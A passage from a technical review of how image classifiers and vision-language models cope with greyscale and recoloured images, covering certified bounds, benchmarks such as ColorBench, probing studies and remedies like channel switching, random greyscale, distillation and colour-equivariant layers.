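High average accuracy over many colours does little to rule out failure when an attacker chooses the colour. Suppose a network classifies each photograph correctly at nine out of ten hue angles, and the angle at which it fails varies between photographs. Its average accuracy is 90%, but an attacker who can choose the angle for each photograph can make it fail every time. Standard adversarial training does not ensure protection against this attack, because it limits changes in pixel values to 8 levels and a colour shift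 can change them by far more.

Hu and Shi tested whether such changes work in the physical world by placing coloured translucent filters over a camera. Their examples include a street sign that a ResNet-50 labelled as a scoreboard or a coral reef once its colours had changed. They give no success rate, so the examples show only that the attack is possible.

### What a guarantee can promise

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) randomly change the colours of every input before the network classifies it. This lets them prove a limit on how much accuracy the network can lose to colour shifts that nobody has tested. The random change largely masks any shift already present in the colours, so accuracy cannot fall far.

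Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to three separate powers, then rescales the picture so that its highest value is the maximum. The size of a shift is the square root of the sum of the squared powers, so doubling red alone has size 1. The random change draws its powers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the average size of the shift across all images is at most ε, then

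accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1, and both accuracies are those of the randomised system. For an average shift of size 1, accuracy could fall by up to 47 points with σ = 0.8, but by no more than 4 points with σ = 10.

The stronger guarantee comes with a loss of colour information. With σ = 10, one channel often becomes hundreds of times stronger than the others. Kumar and colleagues also tried keeping only one randomly chosen channel, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 however large the colour shift. Presumably this works because rescaling cancels any multiplication of a single channel. The network is then immune to these shifts because it receives no colour, much like a greyscale-trained model.

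The guarantee covers both deliberate and accidental shifts, but it applies to accuracy over the whole collection, so individual predictions may still change. It also covers only the specified kind of shift, which does not include greyscale conversion. Making the berry pixel grey would require increasing green 6.7-fold relative to red, while making the leaf pixel grey would require reducing it to about a quarter. No single set of multipliers does both, so the method treats the greyscale version as infinitely far away and the bound gives no guarantee of accuracy on greyscale images.

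### Which tests to run together

A tester who expects varied input should apply luma greyscale, hue rotation at fixed angles, realistic white-balance errors and noise to the same photographs. If the input may include sketches or high-contrast scans, the tester should also test on outlines. For hue rotation, the lowest score at any angle matters as much as the average. If someone might tamper with the colours, the tester should also search for the most damaging colour shift for each photograph.

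Researchers who keep the results for each photograph can count how many the model classifies correctly in every version. If a model scores 85% in greyscale and 80% under a colour cast, those scores alone show only that it is right in both versions for somewhere between 65% and 80% of the photographs.

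## Greyscale tests of models that combine images and language

A vision-language model takes text as well as an image, so its user can change the classes, or the whole task, without retraining it. The result of a greyscale test therefore depends on the wording of the text as well as the image. The model may also give an answer learned in training, such as the colour of a banana, when the image no longer shows that colour.

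### Matching a picture to a description

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a photograph, the user writes a description of every class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP chooses the description whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) attributes many of CLIP's errors on scanned pages partly to ambiguous wording. Because the descriptions are part of the classifier, a greyscale test needs to use the same ones for the colour and greyscale images.

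CLIP's prediction depends on small differences in similarity between the image and each description. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the lemon description and 0.25 to the lime one. CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before the softmax, which gives lemon a probability of 95%. If the similarities become 0.260 and 0.255 in greyscale, the probability of lemon falls to 62%. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.90 between pictures and their greyscale copies in two art collections, and calls the change relatively small. The change may be small, but this average doesn't show how many predictions would change.

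CLIP kept 98% of its accuracy on everyday categories in greyscale, but wrong colours can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a version of CLIP classified 81.0% of ordinary fruit pictures correctly, but only 51.3% of pictures of unusually coloured fruit. For example, its prediction for a yellow aubergine shifted towards "lemon". The greyscale and fruit results come from different labels and photographs, but they fit the earlier distinction between relying on colour and preferring it.

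### Answering a question

Most newer vision-language models write an answer instead of choosing a description. An image encoder, often taken from CLIP, converts the picture into embeddings, and a learned connector passes these to a language model. Greyscale conversion removes the information needed to answer "What colour is the car?" A wrong answer to "How many cars are there?" is better evidence of a weakness in the model, because the grey picture still shows the cars.

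The language model can also answer some questions without the picture. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* by running three models on 42,078 questions from 12 general test collections, with the original images, with greyscale copies and with no image.

| Model | Original (%) | Greyscale (%) | No image (%) | Answers changed by greyscale (%) |
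|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 61.1 | 34.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 63.7 | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 54.7 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 10.4 |

The drops are only 3 to 4 points, but each model got more than a third of its original score without the picture. The no-image score is a better baseline here than random guessing. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the picture added 30.3 points over that baseline in the original version and 25.9 in greyscale, so greyscale removed about 15% of the picture's contribution. For the other two models, it removed 13% and 14%.

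The share of changed answers is again much larger than the accuracy drop. Random sampling does not explain the changes, because the models always gave their most probable answer. But the averages cover all kinds of question, including some about colour in at least one of the 12 collections, MMBench. The drop therefore reflects both questions that became unanswerable and those that only became harder.

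### ColorBench

In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models on 955 multiple-choice questions across ten tasks that involve colour. They then converted the images to greyscale and asked the same questions again. They plot the resulting changes in accuracy without printing the values, so the table gives the direction of the change across all the models, and accuracy in colour for three sizes of one model family, InternVL2.5. The sizes are in billions of weights.

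| Task | Questions | 1B (%) | 8B (%) | 78B (%) | People (%) | Models in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a colour | 76 | 55.3 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 92.0 | Mostly worse |
| Giving a colour's numerical code | 96 | 36.5 | 47.9 | 58.3 | – | Mostly worse |
| Finding an object of a given colour | 77 | 61.0 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 90.1 | Mostly worse |
| Estimating a colour's share of the picture | 80 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 59.6 | Mostly worse |
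| Comparing colours | 101 | 45.5 | 62.4 | 68.3 | 79.8 | Mostly worse |
| Counting objects of a given colour | 103 | 25.2 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 81.3 | Mostly worse |
| Counting colours | 102 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 62.0 | Mixed |
| Reading colour-blindness plates | 157 | 28.0 | 19.8 | 28.7 | 94.0 | Mixed |
| Colour illusions | 93 | 43.0 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 63.0 | Mostly better |
| Camouflage | 70 | 41.4 | 52.9 | 61.4 | 83.8 | Mostly better |

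Larger models generally scored higher in colour. Over all ten tasks, the three InternVL2.5 models scored 38.3%, 45.2% and 48.8%. But Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's size and its change in greyscale. Their measure of that change is

(colour accuracy − greyscale accuracy) / colour accuracy,

which is 1 minus retained accuracy, with no correction for guessing. This matters for the two mixed tasks. Liang and colleagues suggest that colour may be less important there and that some models find other ways to answer. For the colour-blindness plates, which hide a number or word among coloured dots, a simpler explanation is more likely. Questions had three to six options, and most of the open models scored below 30% on the plates even in colour, close to guessing. They had almost nothing to lose. GPT-4o, at 58.6% in colour, had much more, so its greyscale score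 would be more informative than the average direction.

In a colour illusion, the surroundings make two identical patches look different, or two different patches look identical. Removing the colour removes some of that influence, which may explain why models improved on illusions. Two other results support this explanation. Models with larger language components did slightly worse on illusions, with a rank correlation of −0.37, and asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score from 50.5% to 44.1%. Liang and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the model focused on the misleading surroundings. In the camouflage task, an animal shares the colours of its background, so a model may do better when it has to use outline and texture.

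Some of the gains could also come from the questions. One illusion item asks for the colours of two pills and offers "Both are the exact same shade of gray" as an option. That option could become true of the converted picture even if it was false of the original. In colour naming, a model can get credit for a colour that is no longer in the picture, for example if the question asks for the colour of a banana and the stored answer is still "yellow". ColorBench may therefore understate how much the models used the visible colour.

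A separate part of ColorBench avoids both problems by asking only questions whose answers don't depend on colour. It has 493 photographs, each with nine recoloured versions, and a photograph counts as correct only if the model answers correctly on all ten images. A model that was right 95% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would score only 60%. The InternVL2.5 models scored 52.3%, 69.8% and 86.2% in order of size, while GPT-4o scored 46.2%, or 69.9% with step-by-step reasoning. The recolouring rotated the hue of all or part of the picture and did not include greyscale. Adding a greyscale copy to each set would give a cleaner test of robustness than the ten colour tasks do.

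### Seen colours and remembered colours

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, studied how models handle an object's typical colour when the picture is grey. They collected up to five photographs for each of 708 object classes that each have one typical colour, converted the photographs to greyscale and evened out their brightness distribution. They then asked three models three questions. The first was "What color is the object in this image?", and only "gray" counted as correct. The second asked for the object's typical real-world colour, and the third asked for its name. For the two colour questions, they used the most common answer across a class's photographs as the answer for that class.

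| Model | Visible colour (%) | Typical colour (%) | Object name (%) | Typical colour, read from inside the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 23.4 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 42.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.9 | 25.6 | 57.1 | 40.6 |
| PaliGemma | 17.3 | 4.1 | 61.3 | 43.2 |

All three models named the object far more often than they recognised that it was grey in the picture. The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the typical colour is black or white for 168 of the classes, and a polar bear in a greyscale photograph still looks white. But a model that answered "black" or "white" for all of those classes and "gray" for the rest would score 76%, so the scoring doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

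The models' wrong answers are unlikely to come from a lack of colour words. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed models plain patches of colour, and a Molmo model agreed with people on 98% of 111 typical examples. Most of those colours were vivid, however, so the result is weaker evidence about grey. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP tends to choose labels other than black, white and grey for simple coloured shapes. Molmo and mPLUG-Owl both use image encoders derived from CLIP and may have inherited this tendency. Chen and colleagues suggest that the errors come from remembered object colours and habits of response, but they don't report how often the wrong answers matched the object's typical colour, which would show how often the models relied on memory instead of the image.

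The last column shows that the models contained more information about typical colour than some of their written answers showed. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the typical colour from activations in the language part of each model, and tested it on object classes not used in training. The probe was 43.2% accurate on PaliGemma's activations, but the model's written answers were right only 4.1% of the time. Always guessing white, the most common typical colour, would be right 14% of the time, so the low written score is probably due more to a failure to follow the question or an odd answer format than to missing knowledge.

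The image encoder, as well as the language model, can supply the remembered colour. Chen and colleagues also probed five image encoders on their own and predicted the typical colour of grey objects with 40 to 44% accuracy. Two of the five, DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, had learned from images alone. The researchers then converted recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to greyscale. The probes could still recover the typical colour, but they predicted the false colour hardly better than always guessing the most common answer would. The encoder evidently links the shape and texture of a grey strawberry with those of other red things.

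The object-name scores don't measure a drop in accuracy, because Chen and colleagues report results for the three questions only on greyscale images. Many of the objects are also hard to name in any version of the image, since the classes include 50 Pokémon characters. All three models date from 2023 or 2024.

### Results for the leading models of 2026

A search of research preprints found no greyscale test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, either on colour photographs or on ColorBench. Their developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

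The closest result for a strong open model comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which connected the language model GLM-5.3 to an image encoder by training only the connector. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level exam questions with pictures, the model scored 62.9% with the original images and 63.8% in greyscale. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.0 to 2.8 points, so a large loss is unlikely. Colour seems to matter little in these exam questions, though, which often depend on diagrams, graphs and text. On the same collection, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports losses of 0.3 and 1.9 points from changes in saturation, and up to 12.3 points from a zoom blur.

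For closed models, the nearest evidence comes from *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, which compares grey and artificially coloured images. On 64 chest X-rays, the answers of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open Qwen3-VL-235B all depended on the colours, despite an instruction to ignore them. At least one coloured version changed Claude's majority answer on 29 of the X-rays, whereas repeating the question on the grey image changed it on about four. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54% in grey to between 32% and 41% in colour, mostly because it declined to answer more often. X-rays are normally grey, so these models may have been responding to unfamiliar colours. The experiment does not predict how they would handle grey photographs of normally colourful objects, such as lemons.

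### Asking three questions separately

Testers can adapt Chen and colleagues' procedure to any model that answers questions. They ask for the object, the visible colour and the typical colour in separate conversations, so that one answer cannot influence the next, and score each answer on its own. If the model makes a mistake on a greyscale photograph of a lemon, for example, comparing the three answers helps to locate the fault.

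| Object | Visible colour | Typical colour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Grey | Yellow | All three answers are right |
| Lemon | Yellow | Yellow | The model reports a remembered colour as a visible one |
| Potato | Grey | Brown | The model misidentifies the object but knows the colour of what it named |
| Lemon | Grey | Grey | The model reports the visible colour when asked for the typical one |

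Only the object score is comparable with an ordinary classifier's accuracy. To measure an accuracy drop, the tester also has to ask the model to name the object in the colour image, with the same wording and the same list of acceptable names. The tester needs to score the typical colour against both the true object and the object the model named, because a model that has mistaken a lemon for a potato can sensibly answer "brown". For the visible colour, the tester should accept "black" or "white" where the object in the greyscale image is that dark or bright.

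A model that answers "yellow" for an ordinary colour photograph of a lemon may be using the image or what it has learned about lemons. Showing objects in unusual colours can separate the two. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recolours objects and compares a model's answer about the marked object with its answer to a general question such as "What color is a banana?". Asking the general question without a picture also shows whether the model has learned the typical colour. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) uses line drawings with between 0 and 100% of the object coloured in to find how much must be coloured before a model calls it red.

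Telling a model to imagine a picture without colour does not replace converting the picture to greyscale. Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, told models to read colour-blindness plates as a colour-blind person would. GPT-4o read 90.5% of the plates correctly with normal vision, but gave the expected colour-blind answer on only 23.6% and 5.9% of them for the two red–green conditions.

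For models that answer partly at random, the tester should also repeat each question on the original colour photograph. If 6% of answers change between two runs in colour and 16% change between colour and greyscale, the conversion accounts for roughly 10 of the 16 percentage points.

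## Reducing the loss

How much accuracy a repair can recover depends on how much of the drop is shift loss. The choice of repair depends on what the developer can change. Altering the training images takes a few lines of code, adding a teacher network requires training a second model, and using a new kind of layer requires building a new network. Re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics takes less work than any of these, but no one seems to have measured how much it helps on greyscale photographs.

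### Pre-trained weights and altered colours

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of training a ResNet-18. One was training from scratch. The other three started with a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the new dataset, using one of the following: ordinary colour images, images with colour jitter (random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness), or a two-stage method called channel switching. The first stage combines colour jitter with random swaps of the red, green and blue channels, and the second uses unaltered colour photographs.

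| Training | Flowers: colour (%) | Flowers: grey (%) | Birds: colour (%) | Birds: grey (%) | Pets: colour (%) | Pets: grey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.03 | 16.88 | 61.39 | 12.40 | 68.61 | 47.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.37 | 64.77 | 77.39 | 30.99 | 88.51 | 72.06 |
| Fine-tuning with colour jitter | 97.50 | 78.82 | 75.07 | 38.85 | 88.15 | 72.86 |
| Channel switching | 97.15 | 85.44 | 71.50 | 45.41 | 87.16 | 77.65 |

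The pre-trained weights gave the largest single gain in greyscale on all three datasets. For flowers, they added 48 points in greyscale and 5 in colour. A developer who has trained a classifier from scratch on a few thousand images should therefore try pre-trained weights first.

Channel switching shows the network each class in many colours. A red tulip may appear with blue or green petals under the same label, so the network cannot rely on petal colour and has to learn the flower's shape. Much of the benefit survived the second stage, with the flower network still scoring 85.44% in greyscale after about 40 further passes through ordinary photographs. Channel switching involved twice as many passes as the other fine-tuning methods, so some of its gain could come from longer training. Longer training seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, because training on ordinary colours does not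 penalise reliance on colour.

Accuracy on colour images barely fell for flowers but dropped by almost 6 points for birds. Making colour unreliable in the first stage removed a useful cue to the species, and the second stage evidently did not restore it completely. On Tiny ImageNet, channel switching raised greyscale accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered colour accuracy by 3.3. Jitter alone raised greyscale accuracy by 3.0 points and lowered colour accuracy by only 0.1.

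### Random greyscale

None of these methods deliberately includes greyscale images. Even channel switching preserves the contrast between a flower and its leaves, so colour-opponent filters remain useful. A more direct remedy is random greyscale, which converts each training image to grey with a fixed probability p. Training then minimises

average error = (1 − p) × error on colour images + p × error on grey images.

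A common choice for p, the probability of converting a training image to greyscale, is 0.2. About 2% of ImageNet photographs are already grey, yet models trained on them still lose a lot of accuracy when colour is removed, so p probably needs to be well above 0.02. If the software applies hue jitter before the greyscale conversion, one photograph produces several different grey versions, because changing the hue also changes the luma. This should make the network less sensitive to the choice of conversion formula.

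Random greyscale also has a theoretical advantage over jitter when colour is informative. Jitter shows the network blue lemons, which teaches it that yellow is an unreliable sign of a lemon. With random greyscale alone, lemons are either yellow or grey, so the network can learn to use colour when it is present and shape when it is not. Accuracy on colour images should therefore suffer less.

The evidence for random greyscale is indirect. In *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning*, Zhuang (2023) trained three ResNet-18 networks on the small images of CIFAR-10, using both jitter and random greyscale. The networks used contrastive learning, which needs no labels and rewards a network for giving similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. Zhuang then added a classifier to each network and compared them with a ResNet-18 trained on labels.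 The greyscale and retained accuracies are calculated from the published figures.

| Training method | Colour (%) | Drop (points) | Greyscale (%) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 88.14 | 3.35 | 84.79 | 0.96 |
| SimCLR | 87.78 | 4.40 | 83.38 | 0.95 |
| SimSiam | 88.43 | 3.63 | 84.80 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 95.18 | 5.39 | 89.79 | 0.94 |

Zhuang concludes that the contrastive networks are more robust. They lost less accuracy when the colour was removed, but the ordinary network was still 5 points more accurate on grey images. The networks also differed in their whole training method, not just in augmentation. Training two otherwise identical networks on labelled images, one with random greyscale and one without, would isolate the effect of the augmentation.

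Random greyscale did not stop the contrastive networks from grouping images by colour. Zhuang examined 265 images that all three contrastive networks misclassified in the same way and the ordinary network classified correctly. One was a brown aeroplane that the contrastive networks labelled as a horse. Each image's nearest neighbours in the contrastive networks were closer to it in hue than its nearest neighbours in the ordinary network. These images probably exaggerate the tendency to group by colour, because they were all mistakes that the contrastive networks shared.

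### What strong colour augmentation destroys

In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual combination of jitter and random greyscale damages a network's representation of colour. If contrastive training uses the same photograph of a lemon in blue and in grey, the network can give both versions the same output only by discarding the colour. That is harmless for cars and chairs, which come in many colours, but a classifier later built on those outputs may struggle to separate lemons from limes.

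Their alternative imitates changes in the light. It draws a temperature T between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin and uses Planck's law to calculate how strongly a glowing body at that temperature radiates at each wavelength λ:

radiation = 2πhc² / (λ⁵ × (exp(hc / kTλ) − 1)),

where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. Low temperatures give orange light and high ones bluish light. The method converts the spectrum into red, green and blue values, multiplies the photograph's channels by them, and then adjusts brightness and contrast. Suppose a warm light has the multipliers 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The red berry pixel (200, 30, 30) becomes (220, 30, 24), which is still red, whereas ordinary hue jitter could turn it green.

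Zini and colleagues tested the resulting networks under simulated lights. On photographs of fruit and vegetables, the network trained with Planckian jitter stayed almost equally accurate from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin, while the one trained with default jitter became less accurate as the light moved away from white. The test somewhat favours their method, because it applies the same kind of colour change as Planckian jitter does in training. Joining the outputs of both networks raised accuracy by more than 5% on several tasks, but this requires running two networks.

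Planckian jitter is meant to make models robust to changes in lighting. It never removes colour, so there is little reason to expect it to help with greyscale images. Its protection against white-balance errors may also be limited, because it alters finished photographs, like the ordinary colour augmentation that Afifi and Brown tested. Strong hue jitter is a suitable way to improve greyscale robustness only when colour carries little information about the classes.

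### Learning from a greyscale teacher

In knowledge distillation, a network called the student learns partly from labels and partly from the class probabilities of an already trained network, the teacher. Kihara and colleagues trained their students to minimise

loss = (1 − α) × label error + α × T² × teacher mismatch.

The label error is −log of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. The teacher mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

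sum over classes of t × log(t / s),

where t and s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a class. It is zero when the two networks agree completely.

Here T is a temperature that divides the class scores before softmax. The earlier scores of 4 for lemon, 2 for lime and 1 for potato give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 3, they become 53%, 27% and 20%. The softened values make it clearer that the picture looks more like a lime than a potato, which is information a label doesn't contain. Softening also shrinks the training signal, and the factor T² compensates for this. Kihara and colleagues set α to 0.2 and T to 3, so the teacher's term has a weight of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, more than twice the 0.8 for the labels.

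The table compares ResNet-34 students whose teachers learned from different versions of ImageNet.

| Teacher's training images | Student in colour (%) | Student in greyscale (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.90 | 62.45 | 11.45 |
| Colour | 74.72 | 62.97 | 11.75 |
| Greyscale | 74.60 | 69.51 | 5.09 |
| Pure black and white | 64.81 | 56.20 | 8.61 |
| Edge drawings | 71.15 | 65.1 | 6.1 |
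| Event-camera recordings | 69.70 | 64.64 | 5.06 |

The greyscale teacher's student was 6.5 points more accurate on greyscale images than the colour teacher's student, and only 0.1 points less accurate on colour images. Both students trained at the same learning rate. Each network was trained only once, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gain may not come entirely from the teacher. According to the description of the training images, the student received greyscale photographs whenever the software compared it with the greyscale teacher, so it saw grey input throughout its training, much as it would with random greyscale. If random greyscale with ordinary labels produced a similar gain, a developer could skip training the teacher.

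The event-camera recordings, which capture only changes in brightness, came from showing ImageNet photographs on a monitor. The student of the event-camera teacher had the smallest drop in the table, but it scored 4.9 points below the greyscale teacher's student in both colour and greyscale. Its teacher classified only 48.4% of the recordings correctly. A teacher trained on edge drawings, which need no special camera, produced a slightly better student in both conditions.

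The event teacher lowered colour accuracy by 3.1 points for ConvNeXt-Base, 4.2 for ResNet-34, 10.7 for ResNet-50 and 13.1 for VGG-16. It mostly helps with images other than greyscale ones. On edge drawings, its student scored 13.3%, compared with 10.8% for the network without a teacher and 7.9% for the student of the greyscale teacher. The loss in colour accuracy might be acceptable for a collection that mixes photographs with sketches, but the stylised training described earlier reached 25.8% on the same drawings and lowered colour accuracy less.

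### Grey first, colour later

The order of training may matter as well as its content. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues reported on ten children who were born blind and gained sight through surgery years later. Removing colour from pictures markedly reduced these children's ability to recognise objects, but not that of normally sighted children of the same age.

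Their explanation is that newborns, whose colour vision is poor, first have to learn to recognise things mainly from light and dark. The late-sighted children could depend on colour from their first day of sight because their colour vision was already mature. The comparison alone cannot establish the cause, because there were only ten of these children and their early blindness affected much more than colour. The researchers therefore simulated both histories with neural networks. Networks trained first in grey and then in colour coped better with altered colours than those trained in colour throughout, which supports the explanation.

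A developer can copy this schedule without extra resources by converting the images to grey for the first part of training. Ending with colour matters because the object detectors described earlier, whose training ended with grey images, lost accuracy on colour images. Channel switching similarly uses unreliable colours first and natural ones last, and its benefit also lasted through the second stage. It is less clear whether the order helps or whether any mixture of grey and colour images would work as well. Training two networks with the same number of grey images, shown to one at the beginning and to the other throughout, would test this.

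### Networks that share shapes between colours

A classifier trained mostly on red cars may do badly on blue ones, because its filters have learned the shape and the colour together. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) introduces layers that apply each learned shape to several hues. When an object moves across a picture, a filter's output moves with it, a property called equivariance. The new layers extend this property to hue, so shifting the hue of the picture moves the output from one copy of a filter to another.

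In the cube of possible red, green and blue values, all greys lie on the diagonal from black to white. Turning a hue amounts to rotating a colour around that diagonal. For a turn of 120 degrees, the rotation reduces to a swap of channels:

(R, G, B) → (B, R, G).

The layer applies this rotation to the weights of each first-layer filter. A red-minus-green filter with weights 1, −1 and 0 therefore gains two copies, green minus blue and blue minus red. The table shows their outputs before normalisation for the berry pixel (200, 30, 30), the same berry turned green, and grey 81.

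| Filter weights (R, G, B) | Red berry | Green berry | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 170 | −170 | 0 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 170 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 | −170 | 0 | 0 |

Turning the berry green moves every output down one row, and the last returns to the top. This holds for any colour and any filter. If H is a rotation, x a pixel and w the weights of a filter, then

(Hx) · w = x · (H⁻¹w),

because a rotation preserves dot products. Rotating the picture is equivalent to rotating the filter the other way, and the layer already contains the rotated filter. Later layers arrange their weights in the same cyclic order, which preserves the property through the network. Before the class scores, the network pools the copies, so a 120-degree turn of the whole picture leaves its answer unchanged. It can still separate yellow lemons from green limes, because their hues differ by much less than 120 degrees.

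Every grey lies on the axis of hue rotation, so all hue-rotated copies of a filter give the same output on a grey image, and for colour-opponent filters that output is zero. Colour equivariance therefore does not guarantee robustness to greyscale images. Lengyel and colleagues tested their colour-trained networks on hue-shifted images but not on greyscale ones. The table gives accuracy on the original images and average accuracy over hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees, for ResNet-18 networks with about the same number of weights.

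| Network | Flowers (%) | Flowers, shifted (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.79 | 13.41 | 69.71 | 54.72 |
| Ordinary, with jitter | 68.75 | 68.44 | 69.37 | 67.10 |
| Equivariant in two of four stages | 68.38 | 33.32 | 70.02 | 62.26 |
| Same, with jitter | 71.72 | 71.44 | 69.42 | 68.74 |
| Equivariant throughout | 68.18 | 33.33 | 66.85 | 56.90 |
| Same, with jitter | 74.17 | 73.86 | 65.57 | 64.52 |

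An ordinary network trained with jitter was much more robust than a network with the new layers trained without it. The new layers use three hues 120 degrees apart, and accuracy fell at the hue angles in between. The strongest evidence for them comes from flower images, where a network that combined them with jitter was over 5 points more accurate than an ordinary network with jitter. On ImageNet, using them throughout the network lowered accuracy by several points, because the extra copies of each filter leave room for fewer different filters.

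Jitter also raised the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered colour images for five of the eight datasets in the study, including a gain of 4 points on car models. It lowered accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet. The effect of colour augmentation on colour accuracy therefore varies by dataset. For small datasets, the extra variety may help more than the loss of the colour cue hurts.

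The new layers are most useful when some combinations of shape and colour are rare in the training data. In a controlled experiment, Lengyel and colleagues used 30 classes, each a digit in one of three colours, and gave some classes very few training examples. The equivariant network scored 91.4%, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network and 24.2% for one with greyscale input. It could learn the shape of a rare blue 7 from the more common red ones and still distinguish the colours.

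The layers are slow because using them in two stages doubles the number of multiplications in a ResNet-18, and using them throughout nearly triples it. Finer rotations can also push colour values out of range. A 90-degree rotation changes the berry pixel to about (87, 185, −11), and the software has to clip the negative value to zero, so the rotated picture no longer exactly matches the rotated filter.

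*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) avoids this by shifting the hue of the input picture instead of rotating the filters. It uses HSL, also called HLS, where a hue shift never leaves the valid range. This reduced the mismatch more than a thousandfold. The paper also makes networks equivariant to saturation and brightness by adding copies of the picture with shifted values.

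The saturation version helped with stained tissue. Its networks were trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from another, where the staining looked different. Their error rate was 16.1%, compared with 28.9% for a ResNet-50. However, the saturation version made more errors than a ResNet on each of six collections of ordinary photographs. On Caltech 101, for instance, its error rate was 41.6%, compared with 32.7% for the ResNet.

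Equivariance to uniform shifts in saturation does not fully match greyscale conversion. Removing colour takes every pixel's saturation to zero, which is a large drop for vivid pixels and a very small one for pale ones. The grey picture also contains no information about which hue to restore. Software usually gives grey pixels a hue of zero, which is red, so a copy with raised saturation could come out red all over.

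### Recolouring the input

Developers who cannot retrain a classifier, such as one behind an online service, can still change the images they send it. For example, they can use a second network to guess the missing colours, so that the classifier receives images closer to those it was trained on.

In the 2016 colourisation experiment described earlier, Zhang, Isola and Efros found that the VGG classifier scored 68.3% on colour photographs, 52.7% on grey ones and 56.0% on grey ones that their network had recoloured. Recolouring therefore recovered 3.3 of the 15.6 points lost. A VGG network fine-tuned on greyscale images scored 63.5%, recovering 10.8 points, so retraining works much better where it is possible.

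Recolouring cannot recover the true colours, because the colourisation network receives only the grey picture. It can reduce shift loss by giving the classifier's colour filters a plausible input, and it can add information from the network's own training, such as that grass is green. If the network colours a lemon green, as if it were a lime, the classifier receives false evidence that may look convincing, so testers should check confident errors in particular. Newer colourisation networks may do better than this one from 2016, but they too have only the grey picture to work from.

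### Choosing a remedy

If all the input will be grey, as with X-rays or black-and-white archives, accuracy on colour images doesn't matter, and the simplest choice is to train or fine-tune on greyscale images. The loss is often small. Yang and colleagues also trained ResNets only on greyscale images, and their error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of those of colour-trained networks on all six collections of ordinary photographs. On the collections of pets and car models, the greyscale-trained networks made slightly fewer errors.

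For a mixture of colour and grey images, the earlier break-even calculation applies, with p now standing for the share of grey images. If a remedy adds g points in greyscale and costs c points in colour, it pays when

p > c / (c + g).

For the birds, channel switching raises accuracy on grey images by 14.42 points over plain fine-tuning and lowers it on colour images by 5.89, so it is the better of the two when more than 29% of the images are grey. Colour jitter produces a smaller gain and a smaller loss. Of the three methods, plain fine-tuning is best when less than 23% of the images are grey, jitter between 23% and 35%, and channel switching above 35%. For the flowers, channel switching beats plain fine-tuning once about 1% of the images are grey.

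A developer can improve greyscale accuracy without reducing colour accuracy by keeping two models. The software checks whether the three channels are equal, allowing for small differences from compression, and sends grey images to a greyscale-trained model and the rest to the colour one. With Xie and Richmond's pair of ImageNet networks, accuracy would be 73.7% in colour and 73.2% in greyscale. The main drawbacks are the second training run and the extra storage. Sepia prints and pictures with a colour cast would fail the check, so an archive should convert them to greyscale first.

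If the input is always in colour but the lighting or the camera varies, the developer should use an augmentation that imitates those changes, such as Planckian jitter, because a fix for greyscale input may not help. If colour defines the label, as with the ripeness of tomatoes, it is better to reject grey images or send them to a person than to train a model to label them without colour.

### Confirming the repair

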